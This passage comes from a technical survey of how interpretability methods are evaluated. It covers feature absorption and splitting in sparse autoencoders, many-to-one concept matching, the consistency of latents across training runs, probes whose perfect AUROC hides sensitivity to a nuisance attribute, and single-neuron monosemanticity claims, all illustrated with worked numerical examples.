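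*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the absorption score in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, as the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover. The paper takes a low score to mean that the main latent is reliable. But by this definition, a latent that misses three cases in ten scores 30% if other latents cover those cases and zero if none do. Absorption scores should therefore be reported with the main latent's recall.

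### Attempts at repair

Jin and colleagues add a second penalty across each batch of inputs, which discourages using several latents with similar directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate fell from 0.199 to 0.059, while reconstruction stayed about as good. The evidence on splitting is much weaker, since the average number of latents per letter fell only from 1.115 to 1.077, or from 29 latents to 28 across the 26 letters. Their mathematical guarantee against both faults also depends on a condition, which 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked met.

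Another approach builds a hierarchy into the autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested sets of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the smallest set has to use general latents. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, they had even less splitting and absorption than the new penalty achieved, but they reconstructed activations less well. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a specific latent fire only when its assigned general latent fires. On GPT-2 small, this autoencoder did about as well as Matryoshka on splitting and absorption and reconstructed activations better, but many of its latents never fired. A third hierarchical design, based on matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK autoencoder, so good reconstruction is not evidence that each concept is captured by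 a single latent.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting which words occur together in the text consistently reduced absorption on two models. This fits Chanin and colleagues' simulation, where absorption disappeared when the features occurred independently.

Jin et al. and Cao et al. both measured the two faults with versions of the first-letter test. Spelling is convenient because the labels are certain, but it is an unusually clear-cut concept, so a fix that works for spelling might not work for deception.

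### How the matching rule decides the verdict

Suppose a concept is present in inputs 1 to 10 of a test set. Latent A fires on inputs 1 to 6, latent B on inputs 7, 8, 9 and 11, and latent C on inputs 1 to 5.

| Matching rule | Latents used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | A | 0.75 |
| Two latents with the highest individual F1 | A and C | 0.75 |
| Two latents that complement each other | A and B | 0.90 |

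If the score matches each concept to only one latent, B gets no credit for the three cases it adds, just as CEAF gives no credit for the second half of a split entity. But researchers seldom penalise unmatched latents as CEAF penalises unmatched groups, because most latents are unrelated to the concepts that annotators labelled.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, propose a procedure that would choose both A and B. They use autoencoders trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each concept, the procedure first picks the latent that best matches the annotations, then the latent that best matches the cases the first doesn't cover, and so on. It treats the concept as present if any chosen latent fires. It stops when another latent no longer raises F1 or when it reaches a limit, normally three latents.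 By default it picks latents by a variant of F1 that favours precision, because later latents can add cases that earlier ones missed but can't remove their false positives.

In the example, the procedure selects A first, which leaves inputs 7 to 10 uncovered. It selects B second because B covers three of these. C covers none of them, so the procedure stops.

Klotz and colleagues compared this with using the best single latent for each concept. They call that one-to-one matching, although one latent can still serve several concepts. They tested four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, against annotations of 312 attributes in photographs of birds and 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. Combining up to three latents gave consistently higher scores than using one. Taking the latents with the highest individual scores worked badly. With ten latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder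 of size 256, that method had a net score of 0.08 on everyday photographs, while the step-by-step procedure had 0.34. When they allowed up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

Allowing combinations also makes a high score by chance more likely. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the number of concepts that could each have a different set of latents. With sets of up to three, 128 latents give about 350,000 possibilities and 4,096 latents give about 11.5 billion. Klotz and colleagues' procedure doesn't try them all, but it chooses latents using the same annotations that it then scores them against, so a larger pool raises the score. They confirmed this with untrained autoencoders, whose scores rose steadily with size on both sets of photographs. The score of the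 best single latent rose too, because it was chosen from more candidates.

They therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score under the same matching rule:

adjusted score = score of the trained autoencoder − score of the untrained one

The adjusted Rand index makes a similar subtraction but then divides by the room left for improvement. Without that division, a perfect match would score 0.9 if the untrained score were 0.1, but only 0.7 if it were 0.3. The adjusted score, which only subtracts, may therefore be slightly unfair to large autoencoders, but it is still clearly better than the raw score, which would reward size alone.

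All the autoencoders scored well below ordinary linear probes trained on the same image representations. The representations contained some information about the attributes that was not in any small combination of latents the procedure found.

The procedure also handles only one kind of split. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with a "striped belly" that splits into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. Detecting a striped belly would require both latents to fire, but their procedure requires only one, so it would also accept a plain belly or a striped wing. It is better suited to cases like the capital and lowercase "L", where each latent covers different examples. Zhang and colleagues instead require all the latents in a set to fire, which could handle the striped belly but not the two kinds of "L". A report of many-to-one matching has to state which rule it uses, because the two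 can give opposite results for the same latents.

### Do the matched latents respond to the concept?

A combination of latents can match the annotations because of a nuisance attribute. In one of Klotz and colleagues' autoencoders, the best latent for "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis photographs, one of which had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time. In the bird photographs, they changed attributes such as the breast pattern, from solid to spotted for example, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. In the everyday photographs, they removed one kind of object. After checking, they kept 2,933 bird image pairs and 2,534 everyday ones.

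They then measured whether the matched latents changed in the right direction:

response score = Δ(added attribute) − Δ(removed attribute)

Each Δ is the average change in whether at least one matched latent fires. Suppose that in 100 edits from solid to spotted, the "spotted" latents turn on 60 times and off 10 times, and the "solid" latents turn off 50 times and on 10 times. The first Δ is 0.50 and the second is −0.40, so the score is 0.90 out of a possible 2. When an edit removes an object, only the second Δ applies, so the maximum is 1. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero.

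The table shows that, for CLIP, the adjusted matching scores on everyday photographs generally rose as the autoencoders grew and then levelled off.

| Autoencoder | Matching, birds | Response, birds | Response, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises until 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows matching | Falls at large sizes |
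| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows matching | Highest at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Mostly rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

Klotz and colleagues conclude that larger autoencoders tend to match annotations better but respond less well to the edits, most clearly for TopK on the bird photographs, and they recommend moderate sizes. The table shows that this pattern is far from universal. It was also weaker with DINOv2, where Matryoshka's response to the bird edits kept improving with size. Their finding that matching annotations can't replace testing with edits is better supported. Across all the CLIP autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated on birds, but on everyday photographs the correlation was close to zero when latents were combined and negative for the best single latent.

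The edits are imperfect. In a blind recheck of bird images that had passed an automatic filter, annotators rejected about one pair in ten. Latents matched to unedited attributes also changed state, on average in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday photographs. The rate for birds is high enough that a modest response score should be treated as weak evidence, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low.

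### Do two training runs find the same latents?

Researchers also need matching to compare two autoencoders, because the latents have no fixed order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, also called the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, which CEAF uses too. They matched latents by direction, whereas CEAF matches groups by their members. Neither autoencoder is a reference, so the result measures consistency rather than correctness.

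Each latent in an autoencoder has one direction for reading the activation and another for writing its reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between two autoencoders separately by each direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. Two autoencoders for the small model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

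One-to-one pairing could exaggerate the disagreement between two runs when one of them splits a concept. If one run has a single latent for "starts with L" and the other has separate latents for capital and lowercase, at most one of those two can be paired with the single latent. Paulo and Belrose therefore also let each latent match its nearest neighbour, even if several latents shared the same one. The share of matches was almost unchanged.

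That result doesn't rule out splitting, because both rules compare latents one at a time. If a direction is an equal mixture of two others at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, just above the threshold. With a mixture of three, the similarity is 0.58 and neither rule would find a match, even though the three latents together contain the original direction.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of hidden agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, and checked how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They compared only the writing directions, which is one reason their figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's. One-to-one and nearest-neighbour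 matching again gave almost the same results.

Individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but as a set they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where 20 of 100 known features shared a two-dimensional plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the autoencoders recovered the shared plane much more consistently. Different runs can therefore find the same region but divide it up differently. The simulation shows that this can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

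Autoencoders with the standard sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders. In the TopK autoencoders, removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even after an adjustment for how often the latents fired.

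A latent that isn't shared between runs can still have a convincing description, which complicates concept claims. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it would fire, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10.

### A fault of the tool, or real parts?

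Absorption gives the strongest case for treating a split as a fault. In Chanin and colleagues' simulation, the general feature was present in every case, but the autoencoder learned a latent with exceptions because that lowered the penalty. The exception for "short" likewise doesn't reflect any difference in how the word is spelled. Splitting can also be a fault. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. If the model uses the broad category, the autoencoder no longer has a latent for it. Shi and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can still score well on common evaluations after such a split.

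But a concept with a single name may have distinct parts. Chanin and colleagues don't regard separate latents for "L" and "l" as necessarily a problem, since some purposes call for one latent and others for two. Zhang and colleagues show that a concept can also need several latents for geometric reasons. A standard latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along a line, with cold at one end, mild in the middle and hot at the other. No single latent can then represent "extreme temperature", because any boundary that takes in both ends also takes in the middle. Two latents can, with one for each end. A low score for the best single latent would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model lacked the concept or that the autoencoder had failed.

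Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the latents as one useful way of dividing up the activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses. On that view, there may be no correct number of parts. But a claim that several latents make up one concept still needs evidence, and it isn't enough that the narrower latent fires only when the broader one does. Cao and colleagues found a latent that fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", and only when a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was also active. By the usual test, the first latent was a specific case of the second, but the time latent just happened to be weakly active on those words.

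## How can a score miss that one feature mixes several concepts?

When one feature mixes several concepts, its score may not warn the researcher that something is wrong. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that the score of a mixed feature can look perfect. The problem is easier to notice when a concept is spread over several latents, because the best single latent usually gets a low score.

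The proof concerns AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of a probe's accuracy. A probe gives every input a number, and AUROC is the chance that a random input with the target concept gets a higher number than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Let T be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and define N the same way for a nuisance attribute. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is good service in a restaurant review, the nuisance is good food, and α is 0.6.

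| Review | T | N | Pure score | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if someone rewrites only the comments on the food, the pure score stays the same and the mixed score changes by 0.6.

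The proof requires α to be below 1, but a mixed score can have a high AUROC with a larger α if the two attributes usually occur together. Suppose that 90% of reviews with good service also praise the food, and 90% of those with bad service complain about it. With α = 2, the score depends more on food than on service, so it wrongly ranks reviews with bad service and good food above those with good service and bad food. Only one comparison in 100 pairs these two kinds of review, so AUROC is still 0.99. A score that measured only food would get 0.90. If food and service were unrelated in the test data, the mixed score would get 0.75 and the food score 0.50.

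MUC similarly penalizes merged groups only slightly, though merging is a serious error, but the parallel is only suggestive. A merge is visible in the output, and B-cubed can penalize it using the same groups that MUC scored. In the table, by contrast, any cut-off between 0.6 and 1.0 sorts all the reviews correctly, so any score for the resulting groups would be perfect. The mixing affects only the numbers behind the groups. To find it, a researcher has to hold the target fixed and check whether the numbers still depend on the nuisance.

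### Equally accurate probes

Klein did this for the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. Each setting has edits meant to change only the nuisance attribute.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits tried | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service in restaurant reviews | Good or bad food | 210 | 86 |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 1,561 | 1,451 |
| Negative opinion in Amazon reviews | Words such as "not" and "never" | 1,427 | 834 |
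| Negative opinion in Amazon reviews | First-person words such as "I" and "my" | 1,083 | 736 |

People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. In the biographies, for instance, it swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Two language models then compared each pair of texts without knowing which one was the original or what the edit was meant to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judged that it had left the target alone. (For the Amazon reviews, a word list checked that the nuisance had changed.)

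The main measure, called nuisance sensitivity here, is the average change in a probe's score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the average gap in score between inputs with and without the target. For the mixed score in the first table, it equals α, or 0.6. At a sensitivity of 1, changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target does.

Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes per setting in each model, using three methods at seven depths, and varied how often the target and the nuisance agreed in the training data. The next table shows results for 90% agreement and includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, to within 0.01.

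| Nuisance | Equivalent probes, Qwen | Sensitivity, Qwen | Equivalent probes, Gemma | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |
| First person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting the comments on the food moves the score of the most sensitive "service" probe in this group 83% of the way to the opposite verdict on the service. The biographies show the problem best, because the highest AUROC there is 0.998 and nearly all the probes match it. A researcher choosing by accuracy could easily end up with a probe four times as sensitive to gender as another. The 90% agreement is also realistic here, since 85% of the surgeons in the original data are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

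At 90% agreement, even a seemingly strict margin of 0.01 is the whole difference between a score with α below 1 and one with α above 1. AUROC computed on such data therefore provides little evidence about whether a feature mixes concepts.

AUROC isn't even a rough guide to which probes have lower nuisance sensitivity. Among the more accurate probes, its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target doesn't identify the less sensitive probes either. All the near-best restaurant probes responded about as much as they should to edits that changed the service, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

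### Where the mixing comes from

In the two Amazon settings, the probes learned associations from the training sample, even one that doesn't hold in reviews generally. Negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time. The typical sensitivity was then 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation, although negation is the one that naturally goes with the target.

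Training on data where the target and nuisance were unrelated removed most of the effect. Sensitivity for near-best probes was within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings, but it was still between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen in the restaurant setting.

These averages can hide changes that cancel out. For the restaurant probes on Qwen, the typical net effect of a food edit was 0.07, but the typical change in a single review's score was 0.25, up for some reviews and down for others. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved scores by 0.06, but these edits were also smaller. Klein attributes part of this to the geometry of the activations. The directions for good service and good food have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that follows one also partly follows the other, even if its training set is balanced. Such a probe would still be unreliable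 for judging single texts, although its errors average out.

### A cheap way to choose a better probe

Researchers often keep the most accurate of many candidate probes. Klein instead tested keeping the probe with the highest AUROC on development examples where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. This rule requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

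The table shows the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen probe. For the last column, Klein added 35 probes. Before fitting them, Klein removed the directions along which the nuisance varied among training inputs with the same target label.

| Setting and model | Most accurate overall | Most accurate on conflicting cases | Same rule, with added probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
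| Restaurants, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Biographies, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Overall AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average with ordinary probes and 0.007 with the added ones. That drop seems well worth accepting for anyone who already has the nuisance labels.

The rule is not guaranteed to work. In the first table, the mixed score also gets the conflicting cases right, since 1.0 is above 0.6. The rule works in practice because the gap between those cases has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, and real scores are noisy enough for the smaller gap to cause mistakes. Klein also warns against treating accuracy on these cases as a measure of validity. A score that reversed the nuisance would get all of them right without measuring the target.

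Another rule was less reliable. Among probes of nearly equal accuracy, it picks the one whose score is worst at predicting the nuisance when the target is fixed. For negation, this increased the sensitivity. One reason may be that the rule measures whether the nuisance can be predicted from the score, not how much the nuisance changes the score. Without noise, the nuisance can be predicted perfectly from a probe's score whether α is 0.01 or 0.6.

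The study's most worrying result also came from accuracy on conflicting cases, in a fifth setting that Klein reports separately because the judges rejected most of the edits. The target was toxic comments, and the nuisance was any mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. When target and nuisance agreed in 90% of training examples, the most accurate probes usually ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. This result doesn't depend on the rejected edits, because it uses only the original comments and their labels.

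The main results depend on edits that language models judged. Klein could compare the judges with human labels only for the restaurant reviews, where 94% of the accepted pairs were correct. For those reviews, the highest sensitivity among near-best probes was 0.89 on accepted edits and 1.15 on all edits, but the ranking of the probes changed little. The study tested simple linear probes on two moderately sized models, but not SAE latents. Low sensitivity to food also doesn't indicate how sensitive a probe is to, for example, the length of a review.

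### Latents that look separate but don't steer separately

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested latents for several concepts at once. They generated about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment, and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could set how often two concepts occurred together, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. They then trained ordinary probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

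To find mixing and splitting, they first estimated how much each latent i contributes to predicting each concept j. Call this importance R_ij. Two of their measures are

- disentanglement of latent i: D_i = 1 + Σ R_ij log R_ij, summed over concepts
- completeness of concept j: C_j = 1 + Σ R_ij log R_ij, summed over latents

with the importances in each sum scaled to add up to 1. D is 1 if a latent helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. C is 1 if a single latent carries the concept, and it falls as more latents share it. D therefore detects merges and C detects splits, much as homogeneity and completeness do for clusters.

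For both measures to run from 0 to 1, the base of the logarithm must be the number of concepts for D and the number of latents for C. A latent divided equally between two of the four concepts then has a D of 0.5. A concept shared equally by 10 latents has a C of 0.67 in an autoencoder with 1,000 latents and 0.80 in one with 100,000, so the same split appears less severe in a larger autoencoder.

All the autoencoders had high disentanglement (D) and fairly low completeness. Simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly from the full set of latents, but their accuracy generally levelled off only at about 10 latents. Splitting was therefore common, and mixing seemed rare. But D can detect mixing only among the four labelled concepts. A latent that fired on the past tense and on recipes would get a D of 1, because nobody had labelled recipes. Klein's measure has the same limitation,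 since it tests only for a nuisance that someone has named.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the latents, raising or lowering a latent while the model ran and observing what changed. Steering the top latent for a concept often changed several concepts, even in this simplified setting, although high disentanglement had suggested it would change only that one. D is calculated from when latents fire, which depends on the direction a latent reads. Steering pushes the activation along the direction the latent writes, and D doesn't measure what later layers do with that change.

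The study also distinguishes whether latents interact from whether each one is selective. Suppose steering one latent makes a sentence more positive and steering another makes it more scientific, but each also shifts the sentence towards the past tense. If steering both adds these effects together, the latents don't interact, but neither is selective. Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction and poor selectivity. Evidence that two latents don't interact is therefore not evidence that each controls only one concept.

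However, a steering vector's effect can depend on its strength and on which other vectors are added. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector to steer a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, the results show that such directions exist, but not that they are common. Still, a test at one strength can't establish what a direction does at another.

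Mueller and colleagues seem too optimistic when they suggest that, with the best architecture, researchers may not need to worry about correlated concepts unless the correlation is nearly complete. Klein's 90% agreement, a correlation of 0.8, was enough to make a "service" probe depend heavily on food. The suggestion may hold for some autoencoders, but in Mueller and colleagues' own results the probes began to degrade once the correlation passed 0.5.

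### Do single neurons mix concepts?

The concepts mixed in a probe or a latent may not be mixed in the model itself, whose own units are its neurons. Each neuron computes one number for every token. It then multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the activation that later layers read, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

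One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron, which is the best-known example of one that responds to seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, we can't understand the network by reading its neurons one at a time.

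In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata looks separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, called its poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools, and the idea of what counts as one job have all changed since then.

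Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron may have a similar explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

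That makes the neuron easier to understand, but it doesn't make it a good detector of any one thing. If 60 of the 100 tokens that activate the "diy" neuron were actually "diy", its precision for that concept would be 0.60, however clear its history. Coreference scores treat a group containing "the president", "the White House" and "Washington" as a merge error, even though it's easy to see why a program would put them together. Cammarata's 90% is mostly a claim that things share a neuron for understandable reasons, so it shouldn't be read as precision.

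The figure also depends on how strongly a neuron must fire for the activation to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its 50 strongest activations are all on the *Titanic*, and of its next 950, 400 are on the *Titanic* and 550 are on other things. Its precision is 1.00 for the strongest 50 and 0.45 across all 1,000. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job changes with this threshold and with what one considers "one thing", and treats the number as a rough guide.

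### Three ways to count a neuron's jobs

In November, two further studies also concluded that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought, but each counted something different.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Jobs of each pole | One main job for about 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at once | Two in about 1% of cases or fewer |
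| Tigges and colleagues | Distinct causal roles | One role, or one that dominates, for most neurons |

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Including the output can change whether a neuron counts as mixing several concepts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron responds to two unrelated topics but has the same effect on the output in both cases, so it counts as mixed by its inputs and as single-purpose by its output. Neither count is wrong, but only the one based on inputs matters to someone who wants to use the neuron to detect password cracking.

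The 1% figure is therefore not evidence that 99% of neurons would be precise detectors. It also depends on the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap use to translate a neuron's output into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise corrupts some of the averages behind this tool, and their improved version also filters out spurious words. Such errors could make a neuron look more or less mixed than it is, so they don't show that the figure is too low.

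*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, traces which parts of the network make a neuron fire and which parts use its output, then groups similar cases into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are mixed, and that whether a neuron counts as mixed can depend on what one treats as a single concept. Weighting modes by their causal importance makes sense for explaining what a model usually does. But a mode that rarely matters has little effect on the weighted result, much as a rare character has little effect on B-cubed, and that mode could be the one a safety team is looking for.

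They also gave a language model a description of each neuron and asked it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, so a description that gave only the general topic could do well. Telling passages about the *Titanic* from passages about other ships would be harder, for the same reason that Klein's conflicting cases are harder than ordinary ones.

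Tigges and colleagues also found that the model can do without most of its weaker activations. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they were studying on each token, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, shows how much this figure depends on how the neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons, called experts, and to a shared block that is always on. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared block untouched. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

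inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. So even if each neuron were simple, explaining one prediction in a large model would involve a great many of them.

The same study found that a neuron inside an expert may seem selective just because the model routes only a few kinds of token to that expert. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the model's own routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

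How often neurons mix concepts also depends on the texts used to test them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what text Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, prompts meant to break a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron that serves one function in ordinary text might serve another in these cases, which are the ones where people most want to know what a model is doing.

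Other researchers doubt the wider conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90%, since researchers could label most neurons without knowing how they work together. A more direct test would have people label a random sample of neurons under a fixed definition of "one job", and inneratom-ai has announced such a study.

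For now, it seems likely that neurons in current models mix unrelated concepts much less than researchers believed in 2023, because three studies using different methods reached similar results. However, two of the three come from the same company and share an author. The results also fit Mueller and colleagues' pattern of high disentanglement and low completeness. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Mueller and colleagues did find poor disentanglement in the original activations, but they examined the separate numbers that make up an activation, not the neurons examined in these studies.

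A neuron that responds to only one concept isn't necessarily a good detector of it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. Their comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the neurons or the trained classifiers depend more on nuisance attributes.

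## Can narrow features or an untrained network earn high interpretability scores?

In 2023, Bills and colleagues proposed having a language model describe what makes a neuron fire, then scoring the description by how well a language model can predict the neuron's activity from it. Researchers now score the latents of sparse autoencoders in much the same way and call the method automated interpretability. It needs no labelled concepts and can be run on thousands of latents. But it gives high scores to latents that track a single word, and to autoencoders trained on a network whose weights are random.

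### How the score works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version:

1. Choose 200 latents at random, leaving out any that almost never fire.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 passages on which it fires most strongly, and have a language model write a short description of what they have in common.
3. Put together 100 test passages, 50 on which the latent fires at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it is silent.
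4. Give a language model the description and ask it which of the passages make the latent fire.
5. Take the share of right answers as the latent's score, and average over the latents.

Guessing earns 0.5. SAEBench uses the same share of right answers, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ = y]

where M is the number of test passages, y is whether the latent fired and ŷ is the judge's prediction. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge has to say whether they are the ones on which the latent fired.

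### One word counts as much as a broad concept

Every latent counts equally in the average, whatever it tracks. A latent for the word "vegetables" is easy to describe and predict, but one for dishonest promises is harder, even if it works well. The invented example below has two autoencoders with 100 latents each.

| | One-word latents | Broader latents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder A | 80, scoring 0.98 | 20, scoring 0.70 | 0.92 |
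| Autoencoder B | 40, scoring 0.98 | 60, scoring 0.80 | 0.87 |

B has three times as many broad latents and they score higher, but A has the better average.

Singletons have a similar effect on coreference scores, because they are easy to get right and can make the worse program rank first. The parallel is only partial. A program gets singletons right by linking nothing, as the no-link baseline does, whereas an autoencoder has to find a direction that picks out a single word. A one-word latent may also fire thousands of times, while a singleton is only one mention. And researchers can easily leave singletons out of a coreference score, but there is no agreed line between narrow and broad latents.

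### Strong activations and missed cases

The score also depends on how researchers sample the passages on which the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 passages. Its activation is 10 on the 100 that are about fraud and 1 on the other 900, which have nothing in common. Suppose also that the description is "fraud", the judge applies it perfectly, and none of the passages on which the latent doesn't fire mention fraud.

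| Choice of firing passages | Share about fraud | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 100% | 1.00 |
| In proportion to strength | 53% | 0.76 |
| At random | 10% | 0.55 |

The latent's precision for fraud is 0.10 over all its activations, but a reader could suspect this only from the last row. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used the middle method, with 10 firing and 10 silent passages for each neuron.

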